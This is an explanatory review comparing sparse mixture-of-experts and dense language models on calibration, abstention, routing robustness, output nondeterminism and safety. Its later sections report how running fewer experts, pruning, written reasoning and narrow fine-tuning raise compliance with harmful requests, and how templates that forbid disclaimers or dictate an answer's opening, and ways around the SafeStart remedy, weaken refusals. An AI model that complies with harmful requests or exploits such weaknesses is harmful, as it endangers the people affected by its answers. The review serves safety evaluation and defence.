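Equal scores on LifeEval are also weak evidence of equal capability. Nobody can predict a lifespan exactly, so even the best possible predictions would score only 56.8 percent. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0 and 54.5, close enough to that ceiling that models with very different abilities can get similar scores.

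### Calibration as a judge of other models

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, so an overconfident judge can spread errors into later training or evaluation. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one subtly wrong. The table shows the stated confidence of the seven open models.

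| Model | Kind | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Sparse | 77.4 | 11.8 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Sparse | 76.9 | 12.1 | 88.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Dense | 65.7 | 27.3 | 93.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Dense | 59.7 | 31.0 | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sparse | 49.7 | 36.2 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dense | 42.0 | 47.4 | 89.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Dense | 20.3 | 74.2 | 94.5 |

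The two best-calibrated models are both sparse, but they are also the two most accurate. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the sum of accuracy and calibration error in the last column is its average confidence. These sums range only from 86 to 95, while accuracy ranges from 20 to 77. The models seem to report similar confidence however often they are right, so their calibration errors differ mostly because their accuracies do.

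No dense model in the table matches a sparse one on accuracy, but DeepSeek-V3's accuracy falls between those of two dense models, Llama-3.3-70B and R1-Distill-Llama. Linear interpolation between the two gives a calibration error of about 40 points at DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, compared with its actual error of 36. With 350 questions, chance could explain that difference. The advantage also disappears when confidence is measured by token probability. Accuracy and calibration error then add up to about 99 for DeepSeek-V3 and 97 for Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that both models were nearly certain of every judgment.

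The scoring may also exaggerate the weaker models' overconfidence. Guessing between two answers should give about 50 percent, but Llama-3.3-70B scores 42 and Mistral-Nemo 20. The test therefore probably required more than a single correct choice, such as picking the same answer when the order was reversed. A model could then be reasonably confident in each choice and still fail the test.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cannot help compare sparse and dense models, because it measured stated confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which has a published size. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with standard effort, which shows how much a setting can matter when the model stays the same. In each developer's range, the larger model of a generation was better calibrated, which is another reason not to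 compare a large sparse model with a small dense one.

### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on people, companies, paintings and other subjects picked at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asked for a short overview of the subject and three facts about it. For the actor Robin Williams, the facts might be his occupation, place of birth and children. An automated system recorded whether the model declined, described the right subject, or described something else. If the model described the right subject, the system also checked the three facts.

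Weighted accuracy, the benchmark's main score, is a poor basis for matching models. A model gets one of three possible points for declining, so it can reach the same score by giving more correct answers or by declining more often. The sparse Kimi K2 (52.9) and the dense Llama-3.1-405B (52.1) score about the same, but based on the published rates, Kimi K2 gave about 53 percent of the requested facts correctly and the Llama model about 40 percent.

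The table uses these recalculated figures for three pairs of sparse and dense models. The last column shows how often a model declined, as a share of the cases in which it either declined or described the wrong thing. This roughly measures how often the model recognized a gap in its knowledge.

| Model | Kind | Facts correct | Declined | Wrong subject | Gaps recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
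| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sparse | 17.5% | 13.6% | 50.4% | 21% |
| QwQ-32B | Dense | 17.7% | 7.1% | 57.6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sparse | 44.9% | 5.7% | 24.2% | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dense | 47.0% | 6.4% | 25.4% | 20% |
| Kimi K2 | Sparse | 52.8% | 0.6% | 23.5% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Dense | 40.2% | 37.9% | 6.8% | 85% |

The first pair comes closest to a fair comparison. Both models come from Alibaba and got almost the same share of facts right, but the sparse one declined to answer nearly twice as often. However, the dense model, QwQ-32B, is from an earlier generation, so the difference may come from the sparse model's newer training. In the second pair the models are nearly equal, and in the third the dense model declined far more of the questions it could not answer.

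Large differences in how often models decline questions need not come from architecture. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B are both dense, and each described the right subject in 38.8 percent of cases, but Llama declined 31.2 percent of the questions and Gemma only 2.5 percent. Sparse models also vary widely, from 0.6 percent for Kimi K2 to 55.9 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. On average, the eight sparse open models recognized 35 percent of their knowledge gaps and the seven dense ones 32 percent, a negligible difference given the range within each group.

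A model that declined every question would score 100 percent on the measure of recognized gaps, so the Llama-3.1-405B result may partly reflect caution about subjects the model knew well. The automated system also makes mistakes. It matched human judgment 79 percent of the time on whether an answer described the right subject.

### Does knowing more help a model see what it lacks?

Sparse models recall more facts than dense models that reason equally well. The same benchmark provides little evidence that greater recall helps a model recognize its gaps, which would give sparse models better self-knowledge at equal reasoning ability. Across its 15 open models, the share of facts given correctly and the share of gaps recognized are almost uncorrelated (about −0.14).

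Comparing models within a series removes some of the differences in training.

| Series | Facts correct: smaller, larger | Gaps recognized: smaller, larger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (20B, 120B), sparse | 10.6%, 27.2% | 72%, 74% |
| Qwen3 (30B, 235B), sparse | 17.5%, 42.4% | 21%, 28% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 405B), dense | 18.4%, 40.2% | 51%, 85% |

The larger model recognized more of its gaps in all three series, but only slightly more in the two sparse ones. The GPT-OSS pair is the most useful comparison because the larger model has more than five times the total parameters of the smaller one but only about 1.4 times the active parameters. The larger model got more than twice as many facts right but recognized only a slightly larger share of its gaps. This fits the idea that adding experts increases a model's knowledge without much improving how well it recognizes gaps in that knowledge. A single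 pair can't establish that, and the Llama models may differ from the sparse series for reasons unrelated to architecture.

Training for reasoning may make a model less likely to decline questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a test of unanswerable questions, as evidence that such training can lead models to invent confident answers instead. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-R1 got slightly more facts right than DeepSeek-V3 but declined 2.1 percent of the questions, compared with 5.7 percent for DeepSeek-V3. A fair comparison of sparse and dense models would therefore also have to match reasoning training.

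### Predicting one's own success

A model passes a stricter test of self-knowledge if it can predict its own successes better than someone who knows only how hard the questions are. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve each question in tests of general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, with several hundred questions per test.

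The researchers then compared the models two at a time. If models know their own abilities, one that says it can answer a question should do better on it than one that says it cannot. The researchers measured this with a correlation that is 1 when the more confident model always does better and 0 when confidence has no relation to the result. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on one mathematics test. The small correlation on general knowledge disappeared among models with similar accuracy.

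The models seem to agree on which questions are hard and differ mainly in how readily they say they can answer correctly. On questions that some models got right and others got wrong, these shared judgments of difficulty were poor predictors of which models would succeed. A model's self-assessments predicted another model's performance about as well as they predicted its own.

The average of 0.072 on a second mathematics test, an apparent exception, came mostly from pairs with one reasoning model and one model without reasoning training. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported the result. That can be useful in practice, but it takes about as much work as answering and does not show that a model knows its abilities in advance.

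In a further experiment, Moran and Whiting asked selected models the same question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as each model's confidence. They measured how well this confidence separated right from wrong answers with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On general knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku's own judgments scored 0.622, while the average judgment of all the models scored 0.750.

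The study includes the sparse DeepSeek-R1 and several dense models such as Llama-3.1-70B, but no sparse and dense pair from one series. Its result still suggests how a matched comparison could mislead. The sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3-14B are estimated to recall about 50 and 42 percent of obscure facts. If both models judged difficulty the same way and put their own recall at 55 percent, the sparse one would be overconfident by 5 points and the dense one by 13. The sparse model would look better calibrated on facts even though it was no better at assessing its own knowledge. Matching the models on factual recall would remove this advantage.

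### The router as a source of doubt

A sparse model has one possible sign of uncertainty that a dense model lacks. If its router gives nearly all the weight to one expert, it has a clear preference for how to process the token. If it spreads the weight evenly, it has none. Researchers measure the spread with the router's entropy, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of expert *i* among *n* experts:

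$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i.$$

The result ranges from 0, when one expert has all the weight, to 1, when all experts have equal weight. With four experts, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.12, while weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 0.92. The model already calculates these weights, so the signal requires almost no extra computation.

Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, tested this on two dense models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the models' original parameters fixed and added small trainable networks with 16 experts and a router. They then used several measures of uncertainty to try to tell ordinary test questions from harder or more ambiguous ones.

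| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence (highest answer probability) | 0.640 |
| Router entropy | 0.651 |
| Router entropy and disagreement between experts | 0.668 |

The disagreement measure compares the outputs of the chosen experts, which can differ even when the router has a clear preference. Adding it helped a little, but all three scores are low. An AUROC of 0.668 means that, given an ordinary question and a harder one, the measure ranks the ordinary one as harder about a third of the time. The combined method also did not improve the calibration of the answers, with an error of 0.186 compared with 0.175 for a standard router that always runs four experts.

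These results deserve little weight. Four methods have the same AUROC of 0.640, which is unlikely if the researchers trained and tested each one separately. The task was to recognize unusual questions, which is different from recognizing wrong answers because a model can get an unusual question right or a familiar one wrong. Small added experts may also behave differently from those in a model that was sparse from the start.

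Routing probabilities also do not necessarily show whether a model knows an answer, because a router chooses how to process a token and does not check whether the answer is true. For an obscure surname, it might assign a high probability to an expert that handles names, even though that expert has never stored the person's birthplace. Load balancing encourages a router to use many experts, and several of them may handle a common word equally well, so evenly spread probabilities may mean only that the choice of expert does not matter.

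A Bayesian router is designed to measure the uncertainty more directly. It has a range of plausible weights where an ordinary router has one fixed set, so the model can draw several sets and compare the experts each one picks. If the picks change from draw to draw, the training data did not determine which experts should process the token. Saliencro and colleagues note that such methods need extra training or computation, and they did not test one. Even an accurate measure of routing uncertainty would be useful for calibration only if it rose when the model was about to give a wrong answer.

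## Do sparse models behave the same when wording or serving conditions change?

Rewording harmful requests affects sparse and dense models about equally, judging by the one closely matched pair with relevant results. Both kinds can give different answers to the same prompt, mainly because of rounding differences on the server. The clearest difference is that operators can speed up a sparse model by running fewer of its experts, which makes some of these models much more willing to answer harmful requests.

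### How a tiny change can swap an expert

A small change in the numbers that represent a token normally has a small effect on a dense layer's output, but it can make a sparse layer's output jump because the router either runs an expert or leaves it out. Suppose a layer has three experts, runs the two with the highest scores, and rescales their weights to add up to one. For simplicity, each expert outputs a single number.

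| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's output | 1 | 3 | −2 | |
| Router scores, original wording | 2.000 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.54 |
| Router scores, slightly changed wording | 2.000 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 0.19 |

With the original wording, the router picks experts A and B with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 3 = 1.54. When C's score rises by 0.002, C replaces B and the output falls to 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × (−2) = 0.19. If the layer ran all three experts, the same change would lower the output only from 0.789 to 0.787.

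A model with 48 sparse layers makes 48 such choices for every token, so some are bound to be close. *Variational Routing* (2026) measured how often these choices change when random noise is added to the input of a sparse Qwen model. It calculated overlap by dividing the number of experts chosen both times by the number chosen at least once. For a model that runs eight experts per layer, replacing one gives an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78. Average overlap was 0.938 with very slight noise and 0.532 with ten times as much. Two Bayesian routers, which treat the routing decision as uncertain, stayed above 0.61 at the higher noise level. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also found that meaningless noise changes routing, and that the effect depends heavily on a layer's depth.

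Many of these swaps between experts seem to do little harm. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with a quantized version of itself. Quantization left the router's weights unchanged but altered its inputs. The top-ranked expert changed in 31 percent of choices, and the full set of eight changed in 87 percent. Accuracy on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming fell by only 1.8 to 2.6 points.

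One likely reason is that a near-tie usually involves the lowest-ranked expert that still runs, which has a small weight when a model runs eight experts. Shared experts also help because they process every token regardless of routing. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that shared experts consistently reduce the variation caused by random routing.

### Where the choice of expert matters

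The effect of swapping experts depends heavily on the token. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a sparse model's solutions that they had verified as correct. At each token, they tried 32 alternative sets of experts in place of the set chosen in one layer. Each alternative was the same size as the original and drawn at random from the 32 highest-scoring experts, favoring higher scores. They ran the rest of the model normally and recorded the probability it gave to the next token of the correct solution.

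Yoon and colleagues call a token "fragile" if the alternative sets give it an average probability of 50 percent or less, and "confident" if the average is above 90 percent. On the hardest problems in the MATH test, 79 percent of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens were confident and 6.9 percent were fragile. The router's choice gave confident tokens an average probability of 99.6 percent, and the best set gave them 99.8 percent. For fragile tokens, the figures were 40.2 and 60.6 percent.

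| Model | Test | Fragile tokens | Best set's lead on fragile tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH, hardest level | 6.9% | 20.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | AIME (competition mathematics) | 10.5% | 19.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | HMMT (competition mathematics) | 9.2% | 19.0 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 5.5% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH, hardest level | 12.8% | 11.8 points |
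| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MATH, hardest level | 11.9% | 24.9 points |
| OLMoE | MATH, hardest level | 14.8% | 20.8 points |

These figures are for each model's final layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the lead on fragile tokens was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and a middle layer (12.8), where later layers can still correct a poor choice.

The leads make routers look worse than they are, because the best of many random alternatives will look good partly by luck. But the router is still part of the problem. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the final layer's router, less than 0.001 percent of the model's parameters, and slightly improved results on competition mathematics. They attribute the router's poor choices to ordinary training, which gives it no feedback on how well the experts it passed over would have done.

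Swapping experts at a fragile token could change the next word and therefore everything the model writes after it. The study does not show how often rewording causes this. Its random alternatives could replace several experts at once, which is a bigger disturbance than the swap caused by a near-tie between experts. It also included no harmful requests and no dense models, which have uncertain tokens too.

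### How routing can absorb a change in wording

Translation is an extreme form of rewording because it changes the words but keeps the meaning. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared how four sparse models route the same texts in English and 12 other languages. They averaged the router's weights over each text and measured how much this average differed from that of the English version. For languages a model handled well, the differences were large in the first and last layers but small in the middle ones, which suggests that the middle layers route more by meaning than by vocabulary.

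For languages the models barely understood, such as Bambara, routing stayed different from English throughout. In OLMoE's middle layers, this difference correlated with reading comprehension at −0.80 to −0.95. The correlation was weaker in GPT-OSS-20B, at −0.40 to −0.60. The link may be partly causal, because steering middle layers toward the experts used for the same task in English improved scores by 1 to 2 percent.

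A harmful request in French may therefore activate mostly the same middle-layer experts as its English version, while the same request in Bambara may activate different ones. But dense models also process well-known languages similarly in their middle layers, so this does not show that sparse models are less consistent across languages.

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared pairs of English sentences that share a word. The models used more of the same experts when the word had the same meaning in both sentences than when its meaning differed. This difference was clearest in the middle layers.

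There is also a theoretical argument that sparse layers should resist noise better. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) studies a simple linear model in which each input carries useful information in only one of several blocks of numbers, but noise affects all of them. A dense predictor reads every block and so picks up noise from the irrelevant ones, while a sparse predictor with the same total number of parameters reads only the relevant block.

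With one number per block, a signal of variance *s*, noise of variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>, and a probability *p* that a given block is the relevant one, the best predictors multiply the true coefficient by

$$\text{dense: }\frac{ps}{ps+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{sparse: }\frac{s}{s+\sigma^2}.$$

For four equally likely blocks with *s* = 1 and *σ*<sup>2</sup> = 0.25, the dense predictor keeps 50 percent of the coefficient and the sparse one keeps 80 percent. If the true coefficients are all 1, the average squared error is 0.50 for the dense predictor and 0.20 for the sparse one.

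This result assumes that the router always picks the right expert, an assumption the near-tie example calls into question. Sparse layers should handle noise well if it leaves the routing unchanged, but badly if it swaps out an important expert. Sun and colleagues found the predicted advantage in small networks and in classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity, but did not compare complete sparse and dense language models. The theory fits the small robustness gains in *MoE-RBench*, although total model size could also explain them.

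No published study appears to test directly whether paraphrasing changes the answers of a matched sparse and dense pair. The closest evidence is from *PsychoSafe*, where rewording harmful requests raised compliance by similar amounts in the dense and sparse Qwen3.5 models (8.3 and 9.0 points, respectively). A full test would also count the individual requests that changed from refusal to compliance or back, since opposite changes cancel out in an average.

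### Why the same prompt can give different answers

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. In practice, the answers often differ. *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (Best of AI, 2023) summarizes an August 2023 blog post that attributed this variation to mixture-of-experts routing. The blogger had found that GPT-4's answers varied much more than those of most other OpenAI models.

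The proposed mechanism depends on batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. If each expert can process only a limited number of tokens per batch, one user's tokens may fill an expert that another user's tokens would otherwise have used. *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, describes such a model as deterministic for a whole batch but not for a single request. The theory was hard to check because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's architecture.

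In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the problem to a cause that dense and sparse models share. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Kernels, the programs that do a model's arithmetic on a graphics chip, often add numbers in a different order when the server batches a different number of requests together, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

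The laboratory gave the sparse Qwen3-235B-A22B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, so routing added no randomness of its own in this setup. The fix increased the time for a test on a dense 8-billion-parameter model from 26 seconds to 42. SGLang, a widely used serving program, has since adopted the same approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

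Tokens compete for places in an expert only in sparse models, and only on servers that limit how many tokens an expert accepts. Some newer methods also make a token's routing depend on other requests in the batch, by steering it toward experts those requests already use. Ordinary rounding differences could also have a larger effect in a sparse model if they change which of two nearly tied experts is chosen.

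Verma looked for this amplification by giving each of four models a prompt at temperature zero, alone and in different batches, and repeating the test five times.

| Model | Kind | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sparse | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Sparse | 3.8 on average |

The sparse Qwen3 model varied no more than Qwen3-14B, its closest dense match in capability. GPT-OSS-20B varied more, but it comes from another developer. The models also did not all get the same prompt, and the test used so few prompts that it provides very little evidence. In an earlier run of the same test, the sparse Qwen3 model gave four answers and Qwen3-8B gave two, but Verma did not get the same counts when repeating it.

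The output of dense models can vary a great deal too. When Verma changed only the software that computes attention, the dense Qwen3-8B gave different text on 55 percent of mathematics problems, although its accuracy changed by 2.4 points. Safety results can also depend on the software. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the serving program moved the success rate of adversarial prompts by 8.9 points.

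Such differences matter for safety if they turn refusals into harmful answers. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) ran seven sparse models twice on the same 472 harmful requests, changing only the order of the requests. Each request came with instructions not to refuse. Depending on the model, the judge's verdict changed on 8 to 36 requests, or 1.7 to 7.6 percent. The changes in each direction nearly canceled out, so the overall rate of harmful answers stayed almost the same. The researchers did not run the same test on dense models.

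### Running fewer experts weakens refusal in some models

*SafeStart* mainly studies a speedup that only sparse models allow, which is to run fewer experts per token than the model was trained to use. An operator can set a model trained with four experts per token to run only three, often by changing one line of configuration. The chip then reads fewer parameters from memory. Keeping about two thirds of the chosen experts made text generation 15 to 28 percent faster with eight requests at a time. With 128 requests, the gain was at most 5 percent on four of the six models timed, because a large batch uses nearly every expert.

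Earlier work had recommended keeping two thirds of the experts because this barely reduces accuracy. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested how using fewer experts affects refusal, with 472 harmful requests from two public collections, both as written and inside adversarial templates. The table shows results for a template that forbids apologies and disclaimers. Compliance is the share of requests for which Llama Guard 3 classified the model's answer as harmful.

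| Model | Experts kept | Rescales weights? | Compliance, all experts | Change with fewer experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | No | 46.6% | +18.4 points |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | No | 24.2% | +9.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | No | 43.6% | +6.6 points |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | Yes | 41.7% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | Yes | 6.6% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 8 | Yes | 10.0% | −4.2 points |
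| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | Yes | 86.9% | −5.3 points |

Only the first three increases were statistically significant. On those three models, scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by less than two points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. An operator who tested only plain harmful requests could also miss it, because overall compliance with those requests did not change on Qwen1.5-MoE.

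Human reviewers confirmed the largest effect, finding a rise of 13.6 points in clearly harmful answers from Qwen1.5-MoE. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they found a rise of only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The rise was 4.7 points when partial compliance was also counted.

None of the affected models rescales the weights of the chosen experts to add up to one. If a model gives its four experts weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08, dropping the last expert lowers the total from 0.68 to 0.60, so the experts contribute less to the result. Shrinking the total weight without removing any experts raised compliance on all three models, while removing experts and restoring the total raised it only on Qwen1.5-MoE. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from the weaker overall signal rather than the loss of particular experts.

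The two newest models in the table, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, rescale their weights and did not become less safe at this setting. Qwen3-30B-A3B became significantly more compliant only when it ran 2 of its 8 experts, and by then its accuracy had collapsed. The largest model tested had 57 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether much larger sparse models are affected.

Other ways of running fewer experts can weaken safety more. One method, which keeps adding experts until their combined weight reaches a threshold, raised compliance by up to 30.1 points. In a separate test, LExI, which chooses a fixed number of experts for each layer, raised OLMoE's compliance from 15.6 to 46.4 percent. A third method, which skips experts with small weights, had no significant effect at the main setting.

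Most of the change happens at the start of a response. Of the 101 answers that became harmful on Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 already differed from the original at the first token. Running fewer experts only for the prompt and that first token reproduced 91 percent of the increase in harmful answers on Qwen1.5-MoE and 62 percent on OLMoE. In both models, running fewer experts shifted internal activity away from a pattern associated with refusal, and reversing the shift removed most of the increase at the first token.

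The remedy, also called SafeStart, runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response, then switches to fewer. The researchers fixed its settings before testing it on 889 new harmful requests. The table gives the change in compliance, in points, compared with the original model.

| Model | Main test: fewer experts | Main test: SafeStart | New requests: fewer experts | New requests: SafeStart |
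|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +18.4 | −0.6 | +21.4 | +0.6 |
| OLMoE | +9.5 | +1.3 | +10.3 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +6.6 | +0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |

SafeStart kept at least 85 percent of the speedup for batches of 8 and 32 requests. It worked less well on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where it removed only about half of the increase on the new requests.

An attacker may also be able to get around SafeStart by delaying when the model decides whether to comply. When a template dictated the opening words of the answer, Ling-lite-1.5 with SafeStart was 12.5 points more compliant than the original, compared with 6.8 points when the model ran fewer experts throughout. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat SafeStart.

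Dense models avoid this risk, but not every risk from faster serving. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite studies in which compressing a model's stored record of the conversation removed refusals. This method works on either kind of model. A loss of accuracy doesn't always weaken refusal, however. A 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its compliance fell by 8.5 points.

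### Removing experts permanently

Developers can also prune a sparse model by deleting some of its experts to save memory and time. *RAZOR* (2026), which introduces a pruning method, warns that pruning can change safety-related responses even when average task scores hold up. It adds that matching the original model's answers to safety-related prompts does not establish that the pruned model is safe. According to Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, a 2026 study by Szentmiklossy and colleagues found that permanently compressing sparse models reduces safety.

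Some pruning studies include tests labeled safety or ethics, but these tests can miss a drop in how often a model refuses harmful requests. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) reports scores at 25 percent compression on TruthfulQA and on Moral Stories, a test of moral judgment.

| Version | TruthfulQA | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.57 | 52.88 |
| Pruned with MAESTRO | 57.22 | 53.22 |
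| Pruned at random | 57.52 | 55.53 |

Random pruning lowered the TruthfulQA score by only about one point and raised the Moral Stories score. These scores are therefore a poor guide to whether careful pruning preserves safety training. Neither test includes requests for harmful help, so a pruned model could score the same on both and still refuse fewer dangerous requests.

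## Do reasoning and narrow fine-tuning weaken safety less in sparse models?

There is no good evidence that reasoning or narrow fine-tuning generally weakens safety less in sparse models. Written reasoning raises the rate of harmful answers less in the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B than in the dense Qwen3-32B, but by about the same amount as in the dense Qwen3-8B. Small sparse models often change little after fine-tuning on bad examples, but so do many small dense models. In the widest test of open models, the only two models that became misaligned in every run were sparse.

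### Turning written reasoning on

The main evidence for sparse models comes from *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned* (Yan, Xu and He, 2025) and its expanded 2026 version, *When Thinking Backfires*. Both papers study "reasoning-induced misalignment", in which a model answers more harmful requests once it reasons more, even though its extra training contains nothing harmful. Their main test is HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests in ten categories such as malware, fraud and physical harm. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as misaligned.

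Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought. The researchers turned reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of the answer. They repeated the test with 200 requests from HarmBench and 52 from AgentHarm, two other collections of harmful requests. The table gives misalignment rates in percent, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

| Model | HEx-PHI | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
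|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 15.4 → 22.9 | 13.5 → 22.6 | 25.0 → 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 9.8 → 15.7 | 14.5 → 19.0 | 23.1 → 26.9 |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 7.6 → 23.1 | 4.5 → 30.2 | 13.5 → 28.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (sparse) | 7.4 → 14.1 | 10.5 → 15.3 | 17.3 → 21.2 |

With reasoning on, the sparse model had the lowest rate on all three tests. The comparison with Qwen3-32B looks especially strong because the two models had nearly the same mathematics accuracy, 42.1 percent for the sparse model and 42.9 percent for the dense one. The 9-point gap on HEx-PHI, plus or minus about 6, is also unlikely to be due to chance.

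But equal mathematics scores are weak evidence of matched capability here. The accuracy figures are consistent with a test of about 60 problems, the number of competition problems in the study, so each figure could be off by about 12 points. On the Qwen developers' wider set of tests, Qwen3-32B is clearly more capable than the sparse model. The closest match is the dense Qwen3-14B, which Yan and colleagues did not test.

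The dense 8B model's results cast more doubt on architecture as the explanation. Turning reasoning on raised its rates by 6.0, 4.5 and 3.8 points on the three tests, close to the sparse model's rises of 6.7, 4.8 and 3.8 points. Only the dense Qwen3-32B rose much more, by 15 to 26 points. If being dense made a model vulnerable to its own reasoning, the 8B model should have shown a large rise too.

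The results with reasoning off are also hard to interpret. On HEx-PHI, the sparse model and Qwen3-32B had almost the same rate, but the sparse model did worse on the other two tests. The sparse model's mathematics accuracy stayed at 41.7 percent without reasoning, while the dense model's fell to 11.7 percent. Competition problems are very hard to solve without intermediate steps, so the sparse model may have ignored the empty block and worked through the problems in its visible answer. If it did the same with harmful requests, its rates rose less because its behavior changed less between the two settings.

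### Pushing the reasoning toward shortcuts

Yan and colleagues also compared four pairs of dense and sparse models, matched as closely as they could on training data, release date and active parameters. They began each model's response with a short statement in the model's own voice that encouraged one of three bad habits: making things up, looking only for confirmation, or relying on mental shortcuts. One such statement said that common patterns usually work and there is no need to think too carefully. A control version discouraged the same habit.

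The table shows how many points higher the misalignment rate on HEx-PHI was with encouragement than with the control, averaged over the three habits.

| Dense model | Sparse model (total / active) | Dense: difference | Sparse: difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | OLMoE (7B / 1B) | +10.7 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B (30B / 3B) | +2.4 | −2.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini (4B) | Phi-3.5-MoE (42B / 7B) | +11.8 | −0.9 |
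| Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B (47B / 13B) | +23.3 | +26.2 |

The difference was smaller for the sparse model in 10 of the 12 comparisons. This is the study's most favorable result for sparse models, but most of them have far more total parameters than their dense partners and are more capable. The OLMo pair is the fairest comparison because its models reason about equally well. Their average difference here was only 2.3 points, and the dense model did better on hallucination.

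### Fine-tuning on harmless mathematics

The claim that sparse models are less vulnerable also rests on fine-tuning. The researchers trained the models on mathematics problems with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves a model's original weights *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+s\,BA.$$

Only *B* and *A* change during training, and *s* is a fixed scale. This study uses adapters of rank 32, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, each adapter trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

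The 2025 version of the study covers three pairs and three datasets: MATH401 (401 bare arithmetic calculations), MATH500 (500 varied problems) and GSM8K (more than 7,400 grade-school problems). The table gives the change in the misalignment rate on HEx-PHI, in percentage points.

| Model | MATH401 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | +12.17 | +10.45 | +8.70 |
| Phi-3 4B (dense) | +1.46 | −0.55 | +5.75 |
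| Mistral-7B (dense) | −2.61 | +2.49 | +11.28 |
| Dense average | +3.67 | +4.13 | +8.58 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE (sparse) | −4.06 | −0.94 | +1.34 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (sparse) | 0.00 | +0.97 | +0.67 |
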